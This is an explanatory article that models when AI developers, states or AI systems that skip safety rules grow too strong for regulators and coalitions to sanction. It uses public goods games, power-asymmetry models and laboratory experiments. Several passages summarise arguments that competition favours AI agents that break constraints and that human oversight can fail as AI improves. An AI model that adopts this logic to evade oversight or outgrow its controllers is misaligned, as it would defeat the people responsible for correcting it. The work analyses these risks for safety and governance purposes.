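# When AI actors that break safety rules outgrow the enforcers who sanction them

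## What does it mean for a defector to outgrow its enforcers?

A rule-breaker has outgrown its enforcers when no sanction they are still able and willing to impose would bring it back into compliance. Sanctions are a common way to enforce a burdensome rule. A regulator fines a company that breaks the rule, or a group of states cuts off trade with a country that does, and the loss has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. In artificial intelligence (AI), enforcers may become less able or willing to impose such a loss over time, because a developer that skips safety work can become richer and more capable, which usually makes it harder to punish.

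In a hypothetical case, two AI developers each earn $10 billion a year, and a law requires both to test and monitor their models before selling them. The first complies. The second skips most of the work, releases each new model a few months earlier, and wins the customers who want the newest system. After a year, its annual revenue has doubled to $20 billion. The regulator's budget and legal powers have not changed, but the largest fine it can impose, $500 million, has fallen from 5% of the company's annual revenue to 2.5%. The regulator could instead bar the company's models from the market, but banks and some government offices now run on them, so a ban would hurt the country that imposed it.

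The second developer is a *defector*: a company, state or AI system that gains by skipping a safety rule others follow. The first is a *complier*, which follows the rule and bears its cost. The regulator is the *enforcer*, a term for anyone who imposes sanctions on defectors, including a rival company or a coalition of states. The *penalty* is what a sanction takes from the defector. The *punishment cost* is the enforcer's loss from imposing the sanction, including lawyers' time, lost services and quarrels with the defector's friends. In the example, a year of growth halved the penalty relative to the defector's revenue and raised the punishment cost of a ban.

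The second developer avoided the *alignment tax*. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines this as what a developer gives up to make an AI system aligned (roughly, to make it behave as people intend) instead of unaligned, including money, developer time, computing power and performance. The tax could range from zero, where nobody would have a reason to skip the work, to total, where safety work would destroy everything useful about the system and the only choice would be between unsafe AI and none. Here the term covers any speed, money or capability that an actor loses by keeping safety rules.

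Actual taxes lie somewhere between those extremes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after a security incident and early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being watched, and wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. These are one company's own estimates, and the 20% does not apply to everything it runs. Other safety measures impose a much smaller tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to a model's training material, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.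 The temptation to defect will therefore depend a good deal on which rule is at stake.

Real events match only parts of the invented example. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details, and it is unknown whether the omission saved meaningful time. The burden of punishing is easier to see in the case of X, Musk's social media platform, which the European Commission fined €120 million in late 2025 after a two-year investigation. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department then applied to support X's attempt to have the case annulled. The fine was for misleading blue checkmarks, not AI safety, but it shows that an enforcer may have to take on a target's government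 as well as the target. The Commission has had enforcement powers over AI models since August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Unlike the $500 million fine in the example, a fine set as a share of turnover at least grows with the company.

### How defection spreads and how punishment can stop it

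The standard way to study such situations is to ask which behaviour spreads. *Replicator dynamics* are equations in which a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average and rarer when it earns less. They come from evolutionary game theory, where earnings can represent offspring, but they also describe imitation, in which actors copy whoever is doing well. A strategy can spread this way even if the actors are not malicious and do not plan ahead.

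AI developers have said that they may respond to each other in this way. OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, April 2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. This finding is consistent with imitation, but also with each company giving way separately to the same commercial pressure.

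Models that combine replicator dynamics with punishment most often use the *public goods game*. Each of N players decides whether to contribute 1 unit to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a number r greater than 1 and shared equally among all N players, including those who contributed nothing. For AI, contributing stands for keeping the safety rule, the 1 unit is the alignment tax, and the shared pot is what everyone gains from safer AI, such as fewer accidents.

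A player who contributes gets back only r/N of its own contribution. With five players and r = 4, that is 0.8, so the player loses 0.2 by contributing. If all five contribute, each gains 3, and if nobody does, each gets 0. But a single defector among four contributors gets 3.2, more than the 3 it would have earned by joining them. *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, a review by Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), gives the general result that when groups form at random and players copy whoever earns more, everybody ends up defecting if r is smaller than the group size, even though all would be better off if all contributed.

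Punishment changes the sum. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, set out a simple version with players of equal strength before moving on to a population split in two. Every complier punishes every defector in its group. For each defector it punishes, a complier pays a punishment cost c_p, and for each complier in its group a defector loses a penalty f. (Feng and colleagues write λ and γ for these.) If a player's group contains n_C other compliers and n_D other defectors, the player earns:

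```
as a complier:   r(n_C + 1)/N − 1 − c_p·n_D
as a defector:   r·n_C/N − f·n_C
```

Now suppose a very large population in which a share x complies, with groups drawn at random. A player can expect (N−1)x compliers and (N−1)(1−x) defectors among the others in its group. Putting these numbers into the two lines and subtracting the second from the first gives the average advantage of complying:

```
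gap(x) = (r/N − 1) − (N−1)·c_p·(1−x) + (N−1)·f·x
```

The first term is the net cost of contributing, which is negative whenever r is below N. The second is the bill for punishing, and it shrinks as defectors become rare. The third is the penalty that a complier escapes, and it grows as potential punishers become common. The replicator equation turns this advantage into a rate of change:

```
dx/dt = x(1−x)·gap(x)
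```

The factor x(1−x) is zero when everyone complies or no one does, because there is then no other behaviour to copy. Otherwise, compliance spreads if the gap is positive and declines if it is negative.

### The compliance threshold

Both ends can be stable, and the reason is that punishment works better in company. Where almost everyone defects, a lone complier pays the alignment tax and then has to punish the whole of its group by itself. Where almost everyone complies, a lone defector takes a penalty from each of the others, and each of them has only one target to pay for. The full-defection end is stable when the gap at x = 0 is negative, which is always so if r is below N. The full-compliance end is stable when the gap at x = 1 is positive, which requires

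```
(N−1)·f > 1 − r/N
```

In words, the penalties from a full group of compliers must add up to more than the defector saves by not contributing.

When both conditions hold, there is a point in between where the two strategies earn the same. Setting the gap to zero and collecting the terms in x gives

```
(N−1)(c_p + f)·x = (N−1)·c_p + 1 − r/N

x* = [(N−1)·c_p + 1 − r/N] / [(N−1)(c_p + f)]
```

This is the *compliance threshold*. The gap increases with x at a constant slope of (N−1)(c_p + f), so a population that starts above the threshold moves toward full compliance and one that starts below it moves toward full defection. (Feng and colleagues omit c_p from the slope by mistake, but this does not affect their threshold.) The threshold is an unstable equilibrium, so any small change moves the population away from it.

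One of their cases has N = 5, r = 4, c_p = 0.1 and f = 0.8. The numerator is 0.4 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.6 and the denominator is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the threshold is 1/6. If 20% of the population complies at the start, complying earns 0.12 more than defecting, and compliance spreads to everyone. If 10% complies, complying earns 0.24 less, and compliance dies out. A modest minority of compliers is enough here because the penalty is eight times the punishment cost.

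The threshold depends heavily on those two numbers. The table uses the same formula, still with N = 5 and r = 4, and half the population complying at the start.

| Punishment cost c_p | Penalty f | Compliance threshold | Result if half comply at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 | full compliance |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.42 | full compliance |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | full defection |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.92 | full defection |
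| 0.1 | 0.04 | none | full defection |

In the last row, the penalty has fallen below 0.05, the level at which four punishers together take exactly the 0.2 that a defector saves. Below that level, compliance will break down even in a population with only one defector. A year of growth also made punishment more costly and penalties weaker in the invented example, though in the table these changes apply to every player at once rather than to a single large company.

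The equations describe a population so large that luck averages out, so these shares should not be read as forecasts for the AI industry. It has only a handful of leading developers, and one company's change of mind could carry the whole group across a threshold. In the model, every complier is also an enforcer, but Perc and colleagues also describe *second-order free-riders*, who keep the rule but leave the punishing to others. They also describe *pool punishment*, in which players pay for enforcement in advance, whether or not anybody defects. This is closer to how a regulator works, but its drawback is that compliers who fund the pool always earn less than those who do not.

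### Equal strength and constant strength

Two further assumptions matter more for AI. The first is that all players are equally strong. The cost of punishing, c_p, and the fine, f, are the same whoever punishes whom, so a start-up can punish a giant as easily as the reverse. Models with unequal sides drop this assumption. The second is that strength never changes. A defector that has collected 3.2 units a round for a hundred rounds is no harder to punish than it was in the first, because its earnings affect only how many others copy it. Perc and colleagues note that the usual models hold the fine and the cost of punishment constant once they are set. In the exception they describe, cooperators punish harder when defection spreads, but defectors still don't grow stronger. A model has to let defectors grow stronger to show whether there is a last date for effective sanctions.

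The worry that AI will break both assumptions comes mainly from two papers. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition selects for AI agents under weaker constraints, because an agent that will break a law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that those who resist the pressure to hand work over to AI will be replaced by those who do not, and that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy in ways that make them even wealthier.

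These arguments about incentives can be disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, a defector's lead might stop growing too. Hendrycks, however, proposes that cooperating AIs band together to restrain defectors, and concedes that such a coalition would be useless against an agent more powerful than all the rest combined, a limit that does not depend on the pace of progress.

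## Does punishment still work when the two sides are unequal?

Punishment can still uphold a rule between unequal sides, but it works better when the enforcer is the stronger side. In some models and experiments, a strong enforcer keeps weaker actors in line, sometimes more efficiently than a group of equals could. A strong defector is harder to restrain, and that is the case to worry about if skipping safety rules makes an AI developer more powerful. In most of this research, actors stay as strong or as weak as they started.

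### A strong group and a weak group

Besides their model of equal players, Feng and colleagues study a population with two groups, A and B, whose members still play the public goods game together. Compliers punish only defectors from the other group. In the unequal case, A is stronger. A complier from A gives up 0.1 of its own payoff to reduce a B defector's by 0.4, while a complier from B gives up 0.2 to reduce an A defector's by 0.2.

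Let a be A's share of the population, and let x_A and x_B be the shares of the whole population that are compliers from A and from B. Each group has its own punishment cost (c_A or c_B) and imposes its own penalty (f_A or f_B). The average advantage of complying is then:

```
for a member of A:   (r/N − 1) − (N−1)·c_A·(1 − a − x_B) + (N−1)·f_B·x_B
for a member of B:   (r/N − 1) − (N−1)·c_B·(a − x_A) + (N−1)·f_A·x_A
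```

The three terms are the same as with equal players, except that the loss from punishing and the penalty avoided by complying now depend only on the other group. A's defectors face B's weak penalty, f_B, no matter how many compliers A has.

Suppose that N = 5, r = 3, A makes up 60% of the population, and everyone complies at first. A player who stops contributing saves 0.4. A defector from A meets an average of 1.6 compliers from B, who take a total of 0.32 from it, so it gains 0.08 overall. A defector from B meets an average of 2.4 compliers from A, who take a total of 0.96, so it loses 0.56 overall. Only members of A therefore begin to defect.

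Defection then spreads from A to B because only compliers punish in this model, so each member of A who defects leaves one fewer enforcer against B. Once A's compliers have shrunk from 60% to about 37% of the population, they are too few to deter B, even though each can still punish as hard as before. B's members then also earn more by defecting. Their defection removes the last penalties on A, and everybody ends up defecting.

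Full compliance is stable only if neither group's members gain by leaving it:

```
A's members stay compliant if   (N−1)·f_B·(1 − a) > 1 − r/N
B's members stay compliant if   (N−1)·f_A·a > 1 − r/N
```

When A makes up 60% of the population, this requires r to be above 3.4. When A makes up 30%, an r of 2.6 is enough, and the weak point is B because there are too few strong enforcers. With these penalties, the weak point moves from B to A when A reaches a third of the population. Each member of A counts for one player in the game, whereas a few AI companies can make up most of an industry. The lower requirement for a small A therefore shouldn't be read as good news about AI, even though the strong are few there.

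Feng and colleagues also show that imbalance can make compliance collapse in a population where it would otherwise recover. In their example, A makes up 40% of the population, r = 3, and 75% of A and two thirds of B comply at the start. If both groups give up 0.2 to take away 0.4 when they punish, compliance spreads to everyone. They then weaken B's penalty in steps while reducing what A gives up to punish. By their equations, compliance still recovers when B's penalty is 0.35 but collapses in both groups when it is 0.28.

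Their conclusion that unfair punishment inevitably ends in universal defection is too strong. With these values, full compliance remains stable even at 0.2, the weakest penalty they try for B, and a population that began with 95% compliance in each group would return to full compliance. The imbalance does raise the share of compliers needed for recovery.

The result also depends on the assumption that nobody punishes members of their own group. If A's compliers also took 0.4 from each A defector they met, the lone A defector in the first example would lose 1.28 instead of 0.32 and would no longer gain by defecting. So even in a very unequal world, the success of punishment depends a lot on whether strong actors are willing to punish each other.

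### Withdrawing cooperation from a stronger partner

An enforcer can sometimes sanction a defector without spending resources, by ending cooperation with it, as a country does when it ends a technology-sharing arrangement. In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) study this kind of response between partners of unequal power.

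In the main model, two partners meet repeatedly, and each can help the other by giving up c of its own payoff. The strong partner's help is worth (1 + d)b and the weak partner's (1 − d)b, where b is the benefit of help between equals and d measures the power gap. Each partner either always defects or *reciprocates*, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. After each meeting, the two meet again with probability w.

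If both reciprocate, the strong partner earns (1 − d)b − c in each meeting, for 1/(1 − w) meetings on average. If it defects, it gets (1 − d)b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore worth more to it only if

```
w > c / [(1 − d)·b]
```

With b = 3 and c = 1, equal partners cooperate only if the probability that their relationship continues is above 1/3. When d = 0.5, the strong partner needs a probability above 2/3, while the weak one needs only 0.22. When d reaches 2/3, the strong partner will defect even if the relationship is certain to continue, because it loses too little when the weak partner walks away.

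Colnaghi and colleagues found that cooperation declined as the power gap grew, both in this game and in one where a single player's effort is enough to benefit both players. Power here means depending less on the other side, which is different from being able to punish harder. The two often go together, but a sanction based on withdrawal can fail against a defector no bigger than its enforcers if the defector no longer needs what they supply.

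### Enforcers that break the rule themselves

In Feng and colleagues' model, an actor that defects also stops punishing. Real enforcers can break rules and still punish others, as when a corrupt police officer arrests thieves. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán's 2011 *corruption game* allows for this. Players meet in pairs, and each player's strategy determines whether they comply and whether they punish defectors. Enforcers who defect can receive a smaller penalty than ordinary defectors.

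Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) give a simplified version in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*. The table shows what the player in each row earns from meeting the player in each column. It uses the values from their simulations, with a punishment cost of 0.2 and a penalty of 6 for ordinary defectors and 3 for defecting enforcers.

| | Complier who never punishes | Ordinary defector | Complying enforcer | Defecting enforcer |
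|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complier who never punishes** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Ordinary defector** | 4 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| **Complying enforcer** | 2 | −1.2 | 2 | −1.2 |
| **Defecting enforcer** | 4 | −0.2 | 1 | −3.2 |

Suppose everyone is a defecting enforcer. Each player then loses 3.2 per meeting: 3 from the partner's sanction and 0.2 from punishing the partner. A player who gave up punishing would save the 0.2 but would lose 6 as an ordinary defector. Corruption can therefore last as long as

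```
penalty for ordinary defectors > penalty for defecting enforcers + punishment cost
```

A complier who never punishes would lose only 1 per meeting in this population, so such compliers spread too. With the numbers in the table, the population settles at about 48% defecting enforcers and 52% compliers who never punish. An ordinary defector entering this population would do much worse than either. In this sense the corrupt enforcers keep order. Everyone earns about 0.57 per meeting, which is more than the 0 they would earn if all defected without punishing, but less than the 2 they would earn if all complied.

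Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded from their game that society should always punish enforcers more lightly than everyone else, so that enforcers have a reason to keep enforcing. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin disagree, pointing to evidence that corruption goes with lower trust, less investment and more crime. They also show that a small change to the game can undo the corruption.

In the changed model, compliers who never punish make a tiny payment, 0.01 in the simulations, to any enforcer they meet. Without it, they earn the same as honest enforcers when nobody defects, so nothing keeps honest enforcers common. With the payment, honest enforcers earn slightly more and spread. Once they are common, a defecting enforcer earns 1 from meeting an honest enforcer, while another honest enforcer earns 2. In simulations that began with almost all defecting enforcers, up to 80% of runs ended with honest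 enforcers in control.

That figure comes from cases where all defectors faced harsh and roughly equal penalties. When ordinary defectors faced far heavier penalties than defecting enforcers, nearly all runs stayed corrupt. With these payoffs, the honest outcome is stable only if both penalties exceed roughly 2, the extra gain from defecting against a complier. Paying honest enforcers can therefore clean up a corrupt system only while someone can still impose large enough penalties on the corrupt ones.

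Eldakar and colleagues reach a related result in *Hypocrisy and Corruption* (2018), using an evolutionary model in which power makes individuals better at both punishing others and escaping punishment. When power was very unequal, a powerful selfish minority kept the majority altruistic. When power was more equal, altruists punished collectively.

### Why unequal power can both protect and destroy compliance

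These models seem to conflict. Unequal power destroys compliance in both groups in Feng and colleagues' model, but it can preserve compliance among the weak in the corruption game and in Eldakar and colleagues' model. The results differ mainly because strong defectors stop punishing in Feng and colleagues' model, so the weak lose their reason to comply, while in the other two models strong defectors keep punishing and the weak still risk being punished.

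Strong defectors may have a selfish motive to keep punishing other defectors. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin cite Eldakar and Wilson's point that doing so leaves more cooperators to exploit. A dominant AI company might likewise support strict safety rules for its rivals while quietly avoiding them. Most of the industry would then comply, but that would do little for safety if the main danger came from the most capable systems.

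None of the models includes a way for weak enforcers acting alone to bring a strong defector back under the rule. Strong actors that comply do so because others can still impose a large enough loss on them or because they still gain enough from cooperation.

### Experiments with one strong enforcer

Laboratory experiments support the more hopeful part of this picture. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010), groups of four played a public goods game and could then pay to reduce each other's earnings. In four conditions, one player could destroy more earnings per unit spent than the other three could, and in two more, all players had equal power.

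Nikiforakis and colleagues found that unequal groups cooperated as much and earned as much as equal groups with the same average punishing power. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, punished more and earned more. The researchers had seen reasons to expect that inequality could help or hurt cooperation. A single strong player might solve the problem of everyone waiting for someone else to punish, but would also have less to fear from the rest, and the whole group would depend on that player's willingness to act.

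The strong players could have contributed less with little to fear, but on the whole they did not. This is some evidence against the models, in which actors defect whenever it pays. Players did not know who had punished them and so could not retaliate, which may have helped, as Bone and colleagues point out in their report of a later experiment.

In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that inequality among enforcers could help. In their experiment, 216 students in Zurich played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. In each round, one player could steal 50 units from each of the other three. Any one victim could then pay to restore everyone's money. From round 16, the thief also lost 60 units when a victim did this.

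Diekmann and Przepiorka varied how much it cost each victim to punish. Victims recovered more than they spent in the low-cost conditions but lost money in the high-cost ones.

| Cost of acting for the three victims | Thefts that at least one victim punished | Thefts that exactly one victim punished | Potential thieves who stole, once the 60-unit penalty applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 each | 73% | 50% | 39% |
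| 25 for one, 35 for the others | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| 55 each | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 55 for one, 65 for the others | 60% | 53% | 41% |

In the unequal groups, the strongest victim had no more power than the victims in the equal groups, and the others had less. Yet the unequal groups punished more thefts and suffered fewer, because everybody could see who should act. The strongest member usually did so, even at a net loss.

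This matters for AI because one powerful state may well have to do the work of sanctioning a company or a country. The experiment suggests that others might do better to leave the work to that state than to share it evenly. But the experiment did not include a strong defector. The thief could not strike back, and the penalty was 60 units no matter who stole.

### Strong and weak players in pairs

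Bone and colleagues gave the target of punishment more power in two experiments at University College London. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), 120 people played a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators earned 1 unit each and two defectors earned nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 3, and the cooperator lost 2.

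After each round, both players could punish each other. A weak player paid 1 unit to take 1 from the partner, and a strong player paid 1 to take 4. Everybody played 50 rounds with a partner of equal strength and 50 with a partner of different strength. Players could see who had punished them and could retaliate or sit out a round.

*Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) reports the second experiment, in which another 120 people chose how long to cooperate, from 0 to 5 seconds. Both players earned a unit for every second they both cooperated, but whoever stopped first got 6 extra units. Strong players could now take 6 units away from their partner by giving up 1 of their own.

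| Player and partner | Rounds in which the player cooperated (2015) | Defections punished by a cooperating player (2015) | Median seconds of cooperation chosen (2016) | Punishment of a less cooperative partner (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak with weak | 70% | 25% | 2.51 | 19% |
| Weak with strong | 77% | 31% | 3.32 | 14% |
| Strong with strong | 84% | 39% | 3.85 | 30% |
| Strong with weak | 78% | 59% | 3.24 | 41% |

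Strong players punished more than weak ones, most often when their partner was weak. But punishment did not improve the target's behaviour in the next round. In the 2015 experiment, 35% of weak defectors switched to cooperation after a cooperative partner punished them, and 43% switched when such a partner did not. The difference was too small to be meaningful. Strong defectors with a weak partner switched about as often when punished (61%) as when not (59%). When both players were strong, punishment backfired, with 22% of defectors switching after it and 71% without it. In the 2016 experiment, punishment had no detectable effect in any pairing.

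In the 2015 experiment, the partner's last move was a better predictor of whether a defector would switch to cooperation. Defectors switched 48% of the time if the partner had just cooperated and 10% of the time if the partner had also defected. Players seem to have been responding mostly to the prospect of a good or bad relationship.

Punishing power did make a difference. In both experiments, weak and strong players cooperated more with a strong partner than with a weak one. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of a heavy penalty may deter defection even if the penalty does not reform anyone. If so, looking only at behavior after a sanction will understate what sanctions achieve.

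The payoffs also show why a weak player's threat to punish should have been useless in the 2015 experiment. A strong player who exploited a weak partner earned 3, or 2 if the partner punished it, which was still twice the payoff from mutual cooperation. Yet strong players cooperated with weak partners in 78% of rounds. They may have held back because the weak partner could still defect in later rounds. In Colnaghi and colleagues' model, such restraint can disappear if the strong side becomes less dependent on the weak side.

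Bone and colleagues did not expect their retaliation results. In the 2015 experiment, no player retaliated against a weak punisher, but weak players retaliated against strong ones 21% of the time. They also sat out more rounds when their partner was strong. There were only 107 opportunities for retaliation, so the exact rates are unreliable, and in the 2016 experiment players retaliated about equally in every pairing. Still, strength did not protect an enforcer from retaliation in either experiment.

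### When defectors keep what they gain

All of these experiments held each player's strength fixed. Gächter, Mengel and colleagues (2017) let it change in *Growth and inequality in public good provision*. Their 656 participants played in groups of four and began with 20 tokens each. Players divided their tokens between a private account and a group account, and the group account grew by half before all four shared it equally. In each round after the first, players could contribute whatever they had at the end of the previous one. In some groups, players could also pay 1 token to destroy 3 of another player's.

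Under these rules, players gain power by defecting. Suppose three players contribute everything in every round, one contributes nothing, and nobody punishes. The *strength ratio*, q, is the defector's strength divided by the enforcer's, which here means the defector's tokens divided by one complier's tokens. The last column shows the share of their combined tokens that the three compliers would have to spend to reduce the defector's holding to the size of one complier's.

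| Rounds of unpunished defection | Tokens of each complier | Tokens of the defector | Strength ratio q | Share of compliers' tokens needed to remove the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 28.5 | 96.3 | 3.4 | 26% |
| 5 | 36.0 | 164.4 | 4.6 | 40% |
| 10 | 64.9 | 424.5 | 6.5 | 62% |

After three rounds, a single complier could no longer wipe out the defector even by spending everything it had, but the defector could wipe out a complier by spending a tenth of its wealth. Gächter and colleagues describe rich players as largely "immune" to punishment by poor ones. They add that the power to punish may end up in the "wrong hands", because the richest players will usually be those who contributed least.

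Real players behaved less uniformly than the table assumes. In the 10-round games, groups with punishment contributed about 60% of their tokens, while those without it settled at about 35%. But the median group ended with 143 tokens if it could punish and 299 if it could not, and several groups with punishment destroyed all their wealth. The mean was higher with punishment, at 540 tokens against 440, because a few groups did extremely well. In the 15-round games, both the median (248 against 422) and the mean (713 against 1,503) were lower with punishment.

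The evidence that punishment did harm is weaker than these averages suggest. A few very rich groups strongly affect the 15-round means, and a rank-based comparison of the groups shows no clear difference (p = 0.37). The safer conclusion is that punishment did not increase wealth. This still differs from comparable games in which every round starts afresh, where Gächter and colleagues found that punishment did increase wealth.

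They identify two reasons. In the more unequal groups, low contributors punished high contributors more often than the reverse. Much of the punishment also came early, when each token still had many rounds to grow. A token left after the first round could have become about 38 by the end of the tenth if everyone kept contributing everything. In groups with punishment, 1% more inequality in round 2 also went with about 0.5% less wealth in round 10, although other differences between the groups could explain this correlation.

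*The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games* (Rockenbach and Wolff, 2017) reports a smaller experiment that gives another reason for caution about acting early. In it, 72 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Wealth again carried over between rounds, but each extra unit of punishment cost more than the last, to reflect how hard it is for a weak person to punish a powerful one. Under the paper's formula, destroying 10 tokens cost 3.8 tokens, while destroying 100 cost a lone punisher 533.

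Final wealth was again about the same with and without punishment. Among the nine groups that could punish, those in which players retaliated in round 2 or 3 tended to end up poorer. This retaliation was more common where all the high contributors had punished in the first round. Where not all of them had done so, players who were punished tended to contribute more in the next round. Rockenbach and Wolff suggest that successful groups shared an understanding of when and how to punish.

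The table above gives a strong reason to punish early, because punishing takes more resources every round. Rockenbach and Wolff's groups suggest that punishing early can also do harm, if the target sees the sanction as an attack and retaliates. Nine groups are too few to show how large that harm is. Their incentive was also unusual, because players' pay rose much more slowly than their tokens. A player with 20 tokens would have received €2.35, while the maximum of €40 required more than 400,000.

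### Small stakes and fixed roles

In Bone and colleagues' 2016 experiment, a strong player could take at most 12 pence in one round, so a weak player could retaliate at little risk. Bone and colleagues contrast this with cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish. Male cleaners chase females that cheat by biting the larger fish, but the smaller females never punish males, perhaps because a fight could kill them. Weak enforcers may be similarly timid towards an AI company that could withdraw a service their hospitals depend on. Bigger stakes could also make sanctions more effective, since a player that ignores the loss of a few pence might change its behaviour to avoid losing its business. The experiments cannot show whether bigger stakes would do more to deter weak enforcers or to make their sanctions effective.

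In the experiments with fixed strength, defectors also could not use their gains to buy a stronger punishment, and weak enforcers could not build one up. Bone and colleagues kept the size of a sanction constant too, so nobody could start with a warning and escalate. They called the players "type 1" and "type 2", and these labels may not have made players feel dominant or subordinate.

Gächter and colleagues' design lets defectors grow stronger, but only at the compliers' expense. If the compliers stop contributing, the defector stops growing. Even if three compliers keep contributing everything, the defector's strength only approaches nine times that of each complier, and both sides end up growing by about 12.5% a round. An AI company that skips safety work, by contrast, can earn money from customers who have no part in enforcing the rule, and use it to outgrow its enforcers for years.

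## When does a defector's growth close the enforcement window?

The *enforcement window* is the period in which starting sanctions can still bring a defector back into compliance. It closes when the defector gains strength faster than its enforcers can take strength away, which may never happen. When it closes depends mostly on the *growth gap* (the defector's growth rate minus the enforcer's) and on whether the sanction grows with the defector.

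The two models below are illustrations built for this reference. They use round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has fitted them to AI companies. The threshold model lets players in the public goods game differ in strength, and gives the share of compliers that a rule needs. The growth model has one defector and one enforcer, and gives the date when the enforcement window closes.

### How strength moves the compliance threshold

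In Feng and colleagues' game of equal players, compliance spreads if the share of compliers is above a threshold that depends on the punishment cost c_p and the penalty f. Suppose that every defector is now q times as strong as every complier, that punishing one costs c_p·q, and that the penalty is worth only f/q. The threshold becomes

```
x*(q) = [(N−1)·c_p·q + 1 − r/N] / [(N−1)(c_p·q + f/q)]
```

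Both changes raise the threshold, as they did between equal players, but their size needs justifying. The penalty falls to f/q because a company four times as large saves roughly four times as much by skipping safety work, so the same fine offsets only a quarter as large a share of the saving.

A *fixed sanction* carries the same penalty even as the target grows. A *proportional sanction*, such as a fine set as a share of revenue, grows with the target, so f keeps its full weight. Real penalties can fall in between. Among fifteen drug companies in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), the large diversified ones paid the most in total but the least relative to their revenue.

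The table uses the values from Feng and colleagues' example (N = 5, r = 4, c_p = 0.1, f = 0.8). In both columns, the cost of punishing rises with q.

| Strength ratio q | Compliance threshold, fixed sanction | Compliance threshold, proportional sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

With a fixed sanction, full compliance is stable only if

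```
q < (N−1)·f / (1 − r/N) = 3.2 / 0.2 = 16
```

At q = 16, each penalty is only 0.05, and even universal compliance is no longer stable. The stability condition does not include the punishment cost, because nobody has to punish while everybody complies. For the same reason, the threshold for a proportional sanction never reaches 1, but it still rises with q. At q = 16, it requires more than two thirds of the population to comply already before compliance can spread.

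If defectors double in strength relative to compliers every year, the rows of the table are a year apart. A population in which 60% comply starts far above the threshold, but under a fixed sanction the threshold reaches 60% when q is about 2.9, after roughly 18 months. Compliance would be spreading by imitation in the meantime, so the outcome depends on whether the remaining defectors start complying before the threshold overtakes the share who comply.

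A collapse is also hard to undo. Full defection is stable at every value of q in the table, so a population that collapses at q = 17 will stay collapsed if q falls back to 10. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a similar effect in a formal model of the highest penalty the law can enforce while human oversight of AI remains effective. As AI improves, the legal doctrine survives until a measure of difficulty reaches 3.05, then fails all at once. The failed state remains stable down to 1.66, so lowering the measure to 3.0 would not restore the doctrine.

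The threshold model makes an important simplification by tying strength to behaviour, so a complier becomes q times as strong as soon as it defects. That may be reasonable for an advantage such as a faster release schedule, but not for wealth, which takes time to build.

### Why a stronger defector costs more to punish

Economists describe a struggle between two sides with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns what each side spends into its chance of winning. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies it to lawsuits, strikes and wars as well. If the enforcer spends E and the defector spends D, the enforcer wins with probability

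```
p = E^m / (E^m + D^m) = 1 / (1 + q^m)
```

where q = D/E, on the assumption that each side spends in proportion to its strength.

Suppose a regulator and a company each spend $10 million on a case, giving the regulator a 50% chance of winning. The company then grows fourfold and spends $40 million on the next case. If the regulator still spends $10 million, its chance falls to 10/50, or 20%, when m = 1. To get back to even odds, it must also spend $40 million, whatever the value of m, which is why the punishment cost is multiplied by q.

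A fine matters less to a larger company, and if the enforcer can't raise its spending, the fine is also less likely to be enforced. With m = 1, the expected penalty falls from f to 2f/[q(1 + q)], and full compliance stops being stable at a q of about 5.2 instead of 16. The table above therefore describes an enforcer that keeps spending as much as the contest requires.

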